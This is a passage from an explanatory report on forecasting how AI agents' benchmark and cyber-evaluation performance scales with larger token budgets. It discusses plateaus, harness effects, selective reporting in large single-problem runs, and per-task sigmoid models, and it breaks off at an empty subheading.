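If the elasticity stayed at 0.65, a budget of 5 billion tokens would give a horizon of about 280 hours, or seven working weeks, at $15 an hour. If it were 0.31, the horizon would be about 58 hours. The lower forecast deserves at least as much weight as a central estimate, because an agent's elasticity tends to fall as its budget grows. A cautious evaluator would still report the higher forecast too.

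### A slope that changes with each generation

AISI estimated in February 2026 that the 80% horizon at 2.5 million tokens had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models from the past year, the fitted trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If their horizon also doubled every 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens, it would double about every 2.9 months at 50 million.

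After one more year at these rates, the horizon would be six times as long at the small budget and 17 times as long at the large one. Using 20 times the tokens would then lengthen the horizon about 20-fold instead of sevenfold, an elasticity of 1. An evaluator who measured the benefit on this year's agents and applied it to next year's would underestimate the horizon at 50 million tokens by a factor of almost three. Engineers face the same problem when a manufacturer changes a material, because the old activation energy may no longer apply.

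McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved cyber tasks that older ones could not, succeeded more consistently, and used fewer tokens on tasks they could solve. The first two gains were largest on hard tasks, which fits the steeper trend at large budgets. But AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. An evaluator therefore can't get a new model's curve simply by shifting the old model's curve to the left, the way a life tester shifts a failure curve.

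## Seven benchmarks with raised token limits: where the trend flattened

Most of the UK cyber curves were still rising when the tests stopped, so they give little evidence of how such a trend ends. McFadyen and colleagues also raised the token limits on five benchmarks outside cyber, and many of those curves flattened.

### The same set-up for every benchmark

The main experiment covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three successive versions each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). Each model attempted every task ten times. In five of these runs, the model was told after each answer whether it was correct, and the run ended with the first correct answer. In the other five, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved.

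An agent could submit up to 999 answers in one run. When the text of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. A separate model ended the run if the agent gave equivalent answers three or more times in a row. The results for the two cyber benchmarks, with caps of 50 million and 100 million tokens, came from AISI's earlier tests under similar rules.

A task counted as solved once the agent gave a correct answer, even if it later replaced that answer with a wrong one. The curves therefore can't fall.

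### Gains beyond the usual budgets

Evaluators usually limit these benchmarks by tokens, turns or time, and McFadyen and colleagues converted all the limits to tokens. The table shows how much the average score rose between the top of the usual range and the new cap. The last column gives that gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Cap | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
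|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

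TerminalBench scores rose by only 1.3 points, almost as small a gain as HealthBench's, but the TerminalBench token cap was just 1.4 times the usual budget, compared with 625 times for HealthBench. Per tenfold increase in budget, TerminalBench scores were rising faster than those on Humanity's Last Exam, although this rate is rough because it is based on such a small gain.

The two software benchmarks show part of the bend. AISI reports that performance on them rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. If that means 25 percentage points on each, a straight line on a logarithmic token scale would predict about three more points on TerminalBench between 7.3 million and 10 million tokens, and seven more on SWE-Bench Pro between 16 million and 30 million. The measured gains were 1.3 and 0.3 points. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro and extrapolated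 the trend would have overestimated the slope before reaching three times that budget.

The gains also varied widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues report average gains of 11.7 ± 11.0 points on FrontierMath and 11.9 ± 10.4 on Humanity's Last Exam. There were only 12 FrontierMath problems, so each is worth more than eight points. Newer models may also have seen some of the public problems in training.

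### What the plateau test can detect

The plateau threshold from the cyber tests is a gain of one point per tenfold increase in budget, measured over the last doubling before the cap. At that rate, 100 times the budget would add only two points.

The reliability of the test depends on the number of runs. On SWE-Bench Pro, each model made 500 runs with feedback and 500 without. If only one first success comes after 15 million tokens, the slope is 0.7 points, which counts as flat, while two raise it to 1.3, which counts as rising. This probably explains why the SWE-Bench Pro results look so disordered. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 were still rising in both conditions, Opus 4.5 only without feedback, and Opus 4.6 only with it.

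FrontierMath had only 60 runs per model in each condition, five on each of 12 problems. Even if no run first succeeded in the last doubling of the token limit, the true share of runs that do so could be as high as 5%. That slope would add 16 percentage points per tenfold increase in the limit, or 32 over a hundredfold increase. The uncertainty is larger still because runs on the same problem are not independent. A plateau on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence against a large gain at a much higher budget.

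With that caution, the pattern on FrontierMath fits the cyber results. Scores for the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, flattened early, while those for later models generally kept improving to larger budgets, though the split was less clear without feedback. On TerminalBench, scores for all six models were still rising at 10 million tokens, while on HealthBench they had all flattened within the usual 16,000.

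Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Opus 4.6 was still improving at 5 million tokens with or without it, and Opus 4 was still improving only with it. Scores for Opus 4.5 and the three GPT models had flattened by then in both conditions. No model's score flattened before 64,000 tokens, with or without feedback, so the usual budget was too small for all of them.

### Why curves flatten

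A forecaster needs to know why a curve has flattened, because some causes would persist at any budget and others would disappear with a small change to the test.

#### Few tasks left to solve

A score cannot pass 100%, and the newest model's gains on the simulated company network slowed as it approached the full 32 steps. Faulty grading may keep the highest achievable score below 100%. McFadyen and colleagues had two stronger models re-grade a sample of answers to Humanity's Last Exam and found that the original grader had rejected 22 of 184 correct answers. Almost all the grading errors came from three of the 20 questions in the sample. An agent may get no credit on such a question however long it works.

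When faulty tasks cause a curve to flatten, almost all the remaining failures come from a few tasks, which an evaluator can inspect by hand. Faulty tasks would explain the average SWE-Bench Pro curve, which flattened at about 67%, only if about a third of the benchmark's tasks were faulty.

#### Tasks beyond the agent's ability

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model tested on the company network, also plateaued, but at a low level. McFadyen and colleagues think it lacked the ability to go further. In this situation, a larger budget stops helping the agent solve new tasks, and repeated runs fail in the same places.

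Five failures at one task are weak evidence of this. By the same calculation as for GE's compressors, the agent could still have a 45% chance of success on each run. Failures on many similar tasks, at several budgets, are stronger evidence. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test by finding the budget beyond which a model stops solving harder tasks.

Testing a newer model can show whether a plateau came from the tasks or from the older model. Later models kept improving on the same 12 FrontierMath problems with the same token cap, so on at least some of those problems, the plateau came from the older models.

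#### No way to check an answer

AISI finds that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that without a reliable check, extra compute may only add redundant or incorrect reasoning. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the agents had no tools, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens raised scores by 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. On FrontierMath, where they could write and run programs, feedback made almost no difference to the gain (11.9 points against 11.4).

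An evaluator can detect the problem by comparing runs with and without feedback, or by scoring the last answer instead of the best one. Scoring the first or last answer lowered results most on HealthBench, where agents reached a good answer and then changed it. It made no difference on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents kept their correct answers.

Picking the best of several answers can also create an apparent gain. On HealthBench, the share of runs above a set score rose by 14 points between the first answer and the best one. The grader's scores, on a scale of roughly 0 to 1, differed from those of the stronger models with a standard deviation of 0.24. The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so some of the 14 points may come from grading errors. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they are about equally likely in either direction, but that holds for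 an average of many scores, not for the best of several.

#### Repeated attempts and lost context

Most of the failed runs never reached their token cap. Each run with feedback ended when the agent solved the task, began to repeat itself or ran out of tokens. The table leaves out HealthBench, where no answer earned full marks. The last column extends each benchmark's average slope with feedback to 100 times the cap.

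| Benchmark | Solved | Stopped for repetition | Ran out of tokens | Straight-line gain for 100 times the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 64.7% | 30.3% | 5.0% | 24 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 49.5% | 46.2% | 4.2% | 16 points |
| TerminalBench | 65.8% | 21.0% | 13.2% | 18 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 68.7% | 31.0% | 0.3% | 2 points |

A higher token cap could have helped only the runs that ran out of tokens. On FrontierMath, these were 5% of runs, so under the same rules no budget could have raised the score by more than five points. The straight line predicts a gain of 24 points. Its predicted gains on the other three benchmarks also exceed the maximum possible.

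This limit comes from the test set-up. A run that the system stopped for repetition might have succeeded if it had continued, or if the software had told the agent to restart with a different idea. The equivalent in a life test would be removing units early because they looked unlikely to fail, then counting them as never failing.

Comparing long runs with fresh starts helps show whether agents were stuck. McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten shorter runs and counted a task as solved if any of them succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the single runs of 5 million tokens had stopped improving and solved 42% of the questions, while ten runs of 500,000 tokens together solved 61%.

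On SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath, ten shorter runs scored only about three points higher than one long run, so restarting helped little. Three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs. They seem to have made cumulative progress in the long run, which they lost by restarting.

Summaries can also lose information that the agent needs later. The experiment did not measure this separately because every run used the same summarising method. An evaluator could look for it by checking whether agents repeat earlier commands or contradict facts they found before the last summary. The problem is comparable to the pipe engineers' late bend, since a run that never fills the model's context gives no evidence about what happens after it fills.

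#### Limits on turns or time

A curve plotted against tokens may flatten because of a limit on time or turns. The standard TerminalBench rules allow between 10 minutes and 3.3 hours per task, with a median of 15 minutes. SWE-Bench Pro evaluations allow 50 to 250 turns. McFadyen and colleagues surveyed 61 published sources and found that 57 didn't state a turn limit and 47 didn't state a time limit, so readers usually can't tell whether such a limit caused a plateau.

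Longer runs use more tokens per turn, probably because the model rereads the run's growing history at every turn. On SWE-Bench Pro, 50 turns used about 473,000 tokens, or 9,500 per turn, while 250 turns used about 16 million, or 64,000 per turn. In that range, ten times the tokens allows only about three times as many turns. Once summaries stop the history from growing, ten times the tokens should allow almost ten times as many turns, so the curve may steepen at large budgets.

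A test without a turn limit may still have a time limit in its grading. A FrontierMath answer is a short program that has to finish within 30 seconds. If an agent finds a correct method that takes an hour to run, a larger token budget will help only if the agent uses it to find a faster method.

To fix this, evaluators should record why each run ended. If failed runs cluster at the same turn or minute, evaluators should raise the turn or time limit before fitting any curve.

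#### Longer reasoning, worse answers

More reasoning sometimes lowers accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues built tasks on which models did worse the longer they reasoned, including simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes accuracy rising with the length of reasoning, then falling as the output becomes repetitive. It also cites cases in which a model had the right answer but abandoned it for a longer, wrong line of reasoning.

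Long answers are less accurate than short ones on average, but this may be partly because models tend to write more about harder questions. Better evidence comes from giving a model the same questions and changing only how long it reasons. McFadyen and colleagues capped each model call at 16,000 reasoning tokens, because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks there, and extended their runs by adding more calls.

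Their curves cannot fall, so a decline of this kind would look like a plateau. A measure that cannot fall is right for an attacker who can reliably test for success and keep the first exploit that works. For a user who must rely on the agent's final answer, it hides a loss that grows with the budget.

### Past the longest tasks in training

The way the developer trained the model may also have caused the flattening. Tillman argued that early reasoning models stopped improving at about the length of their training tasks, and uses the term "compute extrapolation" for gains that continue beyond that length.

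Tillman defines N so that 99% of the training compute went to tasks that each used less than N. He doesn't use the maximum because one enormous task among a million small ones would set it, even though the model would learn very little from that task. A model shows compute extrapolation if it keeps improving when it uses more than N on a task.

He measures this in two ways. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which improvement stops. The slope, p, compares actual gains beyond N with those that a curve f, fitted below N, would predict:

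score at compute C = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)].

Suppose a model solves 50% of tasks when N is 1 million tokens, and the fitted line rises 15 points with each tenfold increase in tokens. At 100 million tokens, the line predicts 80%. The model reaches 65% there if p is 0.5, and stays at 50% if p is 0. If p is 1 but there is a ceiling at 20 times N, the model follows the line to about 70% at 20 million tokens and then stops improving.

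Tillman expects p to shrink as compute rises far past N. He also thinks many models may have no absolute ceiling, or one as high as a million times N. He expects high ceilings to be easier to reach in mathematics and cyber, where an agent can recognise small steps forward.

The evidence for the older limit is fairly good. *e3*, a 2025 paper on training models to explore, found that most reasoning models at the time did not keep improving beyond the budgets used in their training. It addressed this by training a model to try several hypotheses and check them before answering. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) instead has the model repeatedly summarise its reasoning and continue from the summary. This extended useful reasoning to about ten times the training length, still well short of a hundredfold projection.

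An outside evaluator does not know N but can look for a training limit by comparing benchmarks. If training sets the limit, the same model's scores should tend to flatten at a similar token count on unrelated benchmarks, whereas limits that come from the tasks would appear at different counts. In the seven-benchmark study, scores flattened before 16,000 tokens on HealthBench but were still rising at 10 million on TerminalBench, so no single training limit explains all the plateaus. This comparison is only suggestive, because developers may train on much longer tasks in software than in medicine. A developer could resolve the question by telling evaluators N for each kind of task.

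### When a flat curve starts to rise again

A projection can also be too low. The software that runs an agent, often called a harness, controls what the model sees and when it restarts or stops. A better harness may let the model make further progress with tokens that previously didn't help.

*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) compared two harnesses that gave agents the same workers and the same number of model calls. In the simpler one, a controller read the whole history and chose the next action in a single step. In the other, the controller kept a short summary of progress, listed possible next steps, weighed them against the remaining budget and chose which earlier results each worker should see.

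On ProgramBench, where agents reconstruct existing programs, GPT-5.5 passed 63.7% of tests with the simpler harness and 71.5% with the new one, using up to 1,200 calls per problem. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, passed 58.0% with the same model. With Claude Opus 4.8, the new harness had a much smaller lead over Anthropic's Claude Code, 67.2% to 65.5%. Equal numbers of calls may use different numbers of tokens, so these are not exact comparisons at equal token use.

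The new harness kept improving at token budgets where the simpler one levelled off, but its extra deliberation could make it worse at small budgets. An evaluator who chose a harness by testing at small budgets might therefore pick the simpler one, use it to project performance at large budgets, and mistake its plateau for a limit of the model.

A much smaller change can have a similar effect. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) found that web-search agents quickly stopped benefiting from a larger allowance of searches and other tool calls. When the agents were also given a short, continually updated note of how much allowance remained, their performance rose with the allowance again. This supports METR's advice to tell agents their budget.

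Nobody could have predicted these changes from trends in the old results. An evaluator testing for a dangerous ability should therefore try more than one harness near the largest budget they can run, and treat a plateau as provisional whenever many runs end in repetition or bad choices about what to do next.

### Plateaus in pooled data

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reached a more general conclusion than AISI did. The analysis, done for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined whether limits on training compute could still restrain AI if developers could make up for them with inference compute. It found that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every release period. Over time, scores rose and models could generally use more tokens before their performance levelled off.

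The analysis used public results on four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into eight bands by tokens used and averaged the ten highest scores in each band. He then repeated this for models released in each half-year.

Each band can contain different models, so the line through the bands is not the curve of any one model. In a simple example, each model gains ten points with a tenfold increase in tokens, but the concise one scores higher at the same budget.

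| Tokens per question | Concise model | Wordy model | Average | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70% | no result | 70% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| 100,000 | no result | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The average is flat, and the best result rises and then falls, although both models improve throughout. Pooling can also create a rise that no model shows. If the concise model always scored 50% and the wordy one always 70%, the averages would be 50%, 60% and 70%. Dividing the data by release date reduces these effects but doesn't remove them, because models released in the same half-year still differ greatly in ability and length of reasoning.

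Averaging the top ten adds another bias when the bands contain different numbers of results. Suppose scores in two bands have the same bell-shaped distribution, with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The ten best of 100 results average about 77, while the ten best of 20 average about 68. When few models use very large numbers of tokens, the last band will look worse even if the extra tokens make no difference.

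The two studies also cover different token ranges. Ruiloba Portilla's counts appear to be totals for a whole benchmark. In one comparison, models with less training needed 1.6 million tokens on GPQA Diamond, or about 8,000 for each of its 198 questions, to match models with more training that used 111,300 in total. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 5 million tokens for each question of Humanity's Last Exam.

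Their curves each follow a single model, so they are better evidence for projecting how a particular model will perform. They confirm that some plateaus are real, including those of most models on Humanity's Last Exam without feedback. But scores were still rising at the cap for all ten models in the cyber exercises and all six on TerminalBench, so a plateau in pooled data does not show that every model levels off on every kind of task. Ruiloba Portilla also followed two individual models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, as they used more reasoning, and both models' scores rose on most benchmarks. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens.

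*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also warns against comparing studies by token budget alone, because longer reasoning, repeated sampling and searching among partial solutions fail in different ways. A plateau with one method is therefore no reason to expect a plateau with another.

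## Single problems given very large budgets

In 2026, OpenAI and Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, published results from agents working on single problems that would take people weeks or had gone unsolved for decades. Some of these runs cost far more than an evaluator could spend on each task in a benchmark. These runs can test a projection only if someone also tried smaller budgets on the same problem and forecast the outcome beforehand.

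### A geometry problem solved about half the time

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows barely faster than n. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. Alon, Bloom and colleagues note in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* that the model generated the mathematics in one shot and people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the presentation.

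After verifying the proof, OpenAI ran its models on the problem again with varying amounts of compute and published a chart of the success rate, which rose with the budget to about one half. In the OpenAI Podcast episode *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*, one of the researchers puts the rate at almost 50% when the model has a lot of time. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* gives a similar figure from the chart. The text of the announcement doesn't give the token range or the number of runs at each budget. A 50% success rate would have a 95% interval of 19% to 81% if it came from 10 runs, or 40% to 60% if it came from 100.

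*On LLM Math Capabilities* (Rybin, 2026) compared the curve with what separate attempts would achieve and found that longer reasoning raised the success rate faster. A hundred separate runs, each with a hundredth of the largest budget, would together reach a 50% success rate if each succeeded 0.7% of the time. If one long run is better than many short ones over that whole range, the true rate at the small budget must be below 0.7%. An evaluator who made 20 such runs would then have at least an 87% chance of seeing no successes, which would leave no slope to extrapolate to larger budgets.

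Projecting upwards from the largest budget is much easier. At a success rate of 50%, ten separate runs have a 99.9% chance of producing at least one correct proof, though someone still has to recognise that it is correct. One of OpenAI's mathematicians at first said the proof was definitely wrong, and it took about a day of looking for mistakes to convince colleagues.

The successful run was probably cheap. OpenAI published a 120-page summary of the model's reasoning, and Rybin guesses that the full text was 20 times as long, or 1 to 2 million tokens. That would cost at most $100 at $50 per million tokens, or about $540 at the highest public price. If the guess is roughly right, the run used far fewer tokens than the 50 million AISI allows for one hacking exercise. The expensive part would have been trying enough problems to find one the model could solve.

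Neither OpenAI's announcement nor the mathematicians' paper mentions a forecast based on runs with smaller budgets. Thomas Bloom, who organises a public list of Erdős's problems, had included this problem in his top ten on 16 April. He expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually, but not within a month. The researchers on the podcast had also expected such a result at some point, but the timing surprised them too.

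Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, got a weaker, publicly available model, GPT-5.5, to disprove the conjecture with a small hint. Timothy Gowers, one of the mathematicians who examined the proof, suggests a way to think about a hint's value. A hint of k bits picks one option from 2^k, so a solver without the hint can try every option. If the agent needs t tokens once it has the right hint, the full search takes at most 2^k × t tokens. A seven-bit hint would therefore have an acceleration factor of at most 128.

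That would give hinted tests a useful upper limit, but only if the agent can list the possible hints and would try them all. Gowers adds that a surprising hint helps more than its length suggests. "Look for a counterexample" conveys only one bit of information, but he had thought about the problem himself and had never considered trying to disprove the conjecture.

### Rebuilding programs with a billion tokens

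Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark, developed with METR, in which an agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original, read its documentation and see some example tests. Its version must reproduce the original's output exactly, including on hidden tests. Many coding benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 a task, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). One MirrorCode run cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days.

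In April, Rein (2026) announced preliminary results on METR's behalf in *MirrorCode*. Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines. Epoch AI estimates that this would take a software engineer without AI two to 17 weeks. *AI Reimplements 16K LoC Toolkit in Autonomous Weeks-Long Task*, a summary of the results, puts the cost of a billion-token run at about $550.

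On the harder programs, the agents were still making progress when they reached their token limits. Epoch AI projected from these runs with smaller budgets that Opus 4.6 "would plausibly solve" the hardest program with a higher budget, according to its April post, as quoted by axisofordinary (2026) in *Links for 2026-04-12*. That program was Pkl, a programming language with about 61,000 lines of code. Epoch AI didn't specify a budget or a probability, so a failure at 5 billion tokens would not have refuted the forecast, since Epoch AI could still have said that the agent needed 10 billion.

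Results from June give some reason to doubt the April forecast for Opus 4.6, though they do not test it directly because the leading model was newer. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree in 14 hours for $251 and led the benchmark with 56%, but The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that every model still failed the most complex tasks despite very large budgets.

A forecast for this benchmark also has to state what counts as success. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one on a rarely used command for dates. Epoch AI considers them near-perfect, although they did not solve the task under the strict rule of passing every test. If an agent had a 99.9% chance of passing each of 2,000 tests, independently of the others, it would pass all of them 14% of the time. At 99.99% per test, it would do so 82% of the time. That improvement would barely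 change the share of tests passed but would raise the share of programs fully rebuilt sixfold.

For its current leaderboard, Epoch AI runs each of 30 tasks three times, with up to 10 billion tokens and seven days per attempt. This largely avoids selective reporting, because the tasks are fixed and failures count. Three failures on one task are still weak evidence, since they are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%.

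The time limit may also matter more than the token limit. At the pace of the 19-day run, an agent would spend about $960 in seven days, which at $550 per billion tokens buys under 2 billion tokens, less than a fifth of the allowance. A slow agent's curve could therefore flatten because the agent ran out of time, long before it used up its tokens.

Another reason for caution is that the programs are open source, so the models have probably seen the original code in training. However, agents rebuilt several programs that passed Epoch AI's check for memorised code, and failed on some where the check found signs of memorisation. Memorisation therefore does not explain most of the results, but an unfamiliar program could still need a larger budget.

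### Ten thousand agents for 88 hours

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute set in 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it does not always stay smooth, because under a smooth outside force, speeds can grow without limit in a finite time. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started.

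The agents used about 130 billion output tokens on Navier–Stokes and 300 billion on all the problems OpenAI tried. The software developer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI used a stronger internal model whose cost is unknown, but its executives also spoke of "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). So the spending was probably of the same order of magnitude as the $10 million in Brown's example of a determined state.

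The 130 billion tokens were spread over 10,000 agents, however, so each agent averaged only 13 million tokens and about 270 messages. A single agent writing at the same speed would need 100 years to produce the total, so extending its inference-scaling curve to 130 billion tokens would predict the result of a run that nobody could carry out. A useful curve would instead show how results change as the number of cooperating agents grows from one to 10, 100 and 1,000, but OpenAI has not published one for this problem.

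The closest thing to a smaller run addressed a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents settled it in about 50 hours, or about 5,000 agent-hours, compared with up to 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI then gave the Euler solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, so the smaller run became part of the larger one and can't serve as a separate point on a curve.

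The system also changed during the run. OpenAI moved agents over from other problems, replaced the model with a version that had trained for longer, and used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. A life tester who changed the material halfway through a test could not tell how long either material would last. Similarly, nobody can tell from this run what 1,000 agents would have achieved, or what 10,000 would have achieved without the new model and the shared ideas.

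OpenAI started the effort after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved and seeing a jump in its new model's benchmark results. It did not start from a forecast, and its account gives no advance estimate of the tokens or agents needed. The rumours may also have given OpenAI a hint about where to direct its compute. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see the work behind the rumours, by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, before that work was released. It thinks it unlikely that de-identified data from the mathematicians' use of its products helped to improve its models, but cannot rule this out.

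Results on the same problem are hard to compare when some come from several model instances working together. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem* reports that, according to Anthropic staff, Claude Mythos could also disprove the unit-distance conjecture. They used several separate instances, then had one summarise the ideas and distribute them to others. Without a success rate or a total token count, this result can't be placed on OpenAI's curve. Even with those figures, it would describe a group of agents, while OpenAI's curve describes one model reasoning for longer.

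### The attempts that failed

Companies that announce proofs seldom list the problems on which the same method failed. Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, noticed this when OpenAI published solutions to ten mathematical problems whose main results had not advanced for at least a decade. The company said it had spent less than $2,000 on each, at the token prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not say how many other problems it had failed to solve with the same budget. The interpretation of the result depends on that number, as the table shows for three possible values.

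| Problems attempted at up to $2,000 each | Share solved | Highest possible cost per solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | $2,000 |
| 100 | 10% | $20,000 |
| 1,000 | 1% | $200,000 |

The larger numbers are plausible. Daniel Litt, another mathematician who commented on the unit-distance proof, observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from working through entire lists of problems and solving some of them.

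Even an accurate overall success rate is not enough to project results at larger budgets. Rybin estimates that GPT-5.5 Pro solves 0.4% of minor open problems in one attempt. If it always solves the same 0.4% and never the rest, 1,000 attempts per problem would still solve only 0.4%. If every problem had a 0.4% chance of being solved on each attempt, 100 attempts per problem would solve 33% of them and 1,000 would solve 98%. Rybin thinks the first case is closer to the truth but wants more experiments. Repeated attempts at the failed problems would help to decide between the two, so forecasters need records of those attempts most.

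Selective reporting biases the unit-distance curve less. OpenAI measured the curve after the discovery, so if it counted only new runs, the luck of the first success did not inflate the rate. The choice of problem still introduces bias, because OpenAI's model had already solved this one, and solved problems tend to have higher success rates than the rest of the list. The Navier–Stokes result has not been repeated. If the whole effort counts as one trial, its success shows with 95% confidence only that the chance of success was above 5%.

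The unsolved problems supply right-censored observations, but these provide little information. In the Device-A heat test, the surviving units were informative because others of the same type had failed, which established a time scale. When a single problem stays unsolved at every tested budget, there are no solved problems of the same type to establish a comparable scale. The problem could need twice the largest tested budget, or the agent could be unable to solve it at any budget.

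OpenAI used about 170 billion output tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes, including Euler, and moved agents off the other Millennium problems because Navier–Stokes looked more promising. Standard methods for censored data assume that the reason for stopping a run is unrelated to how soon it would have succeeded. The abandoned problems were probably harder, so treating them as ordinary unfinished runs would make a forecast too optimistic.

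### What a laboratory would have to publish

A laboratory could turn runs like these into a proper test with fairly modest changes. Before any large run, it would choose the problems and publish the list, or deposit it with an outside body if the problems had to stay secret. It would run the model on all of them at several small budgets and publish the results, including the budgets at which the model solved nothing. It would then use these results to forecast the share of problems solved at a specified larger budget, with a range.

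The large runs would use the same model, software and number of agents as the forecast assumed. If the laboratory upgraded the model partway through, the upgraded version would need its own forecast. The laboratory would report every attempt, including abandoned ones, with the tokens used and the reason the attempt ended. For groups of agents, the smaller tests would have to vary both group size and tokens per agent.

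A test of this kind could be fairly small. In the earlier token-budget example, the straight line predicts 80% success at 1 billion tokens and the curve with a ceiling predicts 59%. One run on each of 50 tasks at that budget would separate the two forecasts by about three standard errors. At MirrorCode's reported cost of $550 per billion tokens, those runs would cost about $27,500. AISI still lists as an open question whether cheaper runs can predict high-budget performance. Epoch AI's leaderboard already has fixed tasks and repeated attempts, so a dated forecast based on the early part of each run would be a natural addition.

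The same design would be too expensive at the scale of Navier–Stokes, since 50 problems at $6.5 million each would cost $325 million. A laboratory could instead record a probability of success before each very large run it already planned, and publish all of these predictions later. If it gave each of 20 runs a 70% chance and only eight succeeded, the result would be surprising, because with accurate predictions so few successes would occur only about once in 200 times.

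## A forecast for 100 million tokens from runs stopped at one million

A laboratory that publishes a forecast before a large run needs a formula for how success depends on tokens. In their 2026 paper, Jorgensen and colleagues model each task separately, arguing that the formula should not be derived from the benchmark average. They test how much they can learn from a few short runs.

### One curve for each task

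For a single task, the curve gives the probability that a run succeeds within a given number of tokens. The logarithm of the tokens needed to succeed varies little between runs on the same task, so this probability rises from near zero to its maximum over a narrow range of budgets. Jorgensen and colleagues use a random-walk model to justify approximating this rise with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve.

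A simple random walk shows why the range is narrow. Suppose an agent must get 25 steps ahead of where it started. Each step uses 20,000 tokens and has a 75% chance of taking the agent forward and a 25% chance of taking it back. The agent gains half a step on average, so it needs about 50 steps, or 1 million tokens, with a standard deviation of 12 steps. Good and bad luck largely cancel out over that many steps, so raising the chance of success from 10% to 90% takes only about 1.9 times the tokens, or 1.4 times if the task requires 100 steps of progress. If the agent made independent attempts at the problem instead, the same increase would take about 22 times the tokens.

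This makes short runs uninformative about long tasks. A cap of 1 million tokens allows 50 steps, so no capped run can make 100 steps of progress, however many the evaluator makes. If the agent instead makes independent guesses and takes a median of 5 million tokens to hit the right answer, 13% of runs hit it within the first million.

The walk may also explain why some tasks stay unsolved. If only 45% of steps go forward, the agent has a 0.7% chance of ever getting 25 steps ahead. If 55% do, it always gets there, in 250 steps on average. So a modest improvement in single steps can make a nearly impossible task solvable. This is only an illustration, but it would fit Jorgensen and colleagues' finding that new models solve new tasks that are hard to predict.

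A convenient formula for the sigmoid is

P(B) = c / (1 + (m/B)^s),

where B is the budget, c is the highest success probability the agent can reach, m is the budget at which it reaches half of c, and s sets how steep the climb is. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, fitted this formula to the average accuracy of open models whose reasoning they cut off at different lengths. S-shaped curves predicted held-out results better than a power law did. The three researchers interpret P/c as the probability that a solution fits within the budget, which makes m the median solution length. An evaluator can check that interpretation by comparing m with the lengths of actual solutions.

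### What 20 short runs can show

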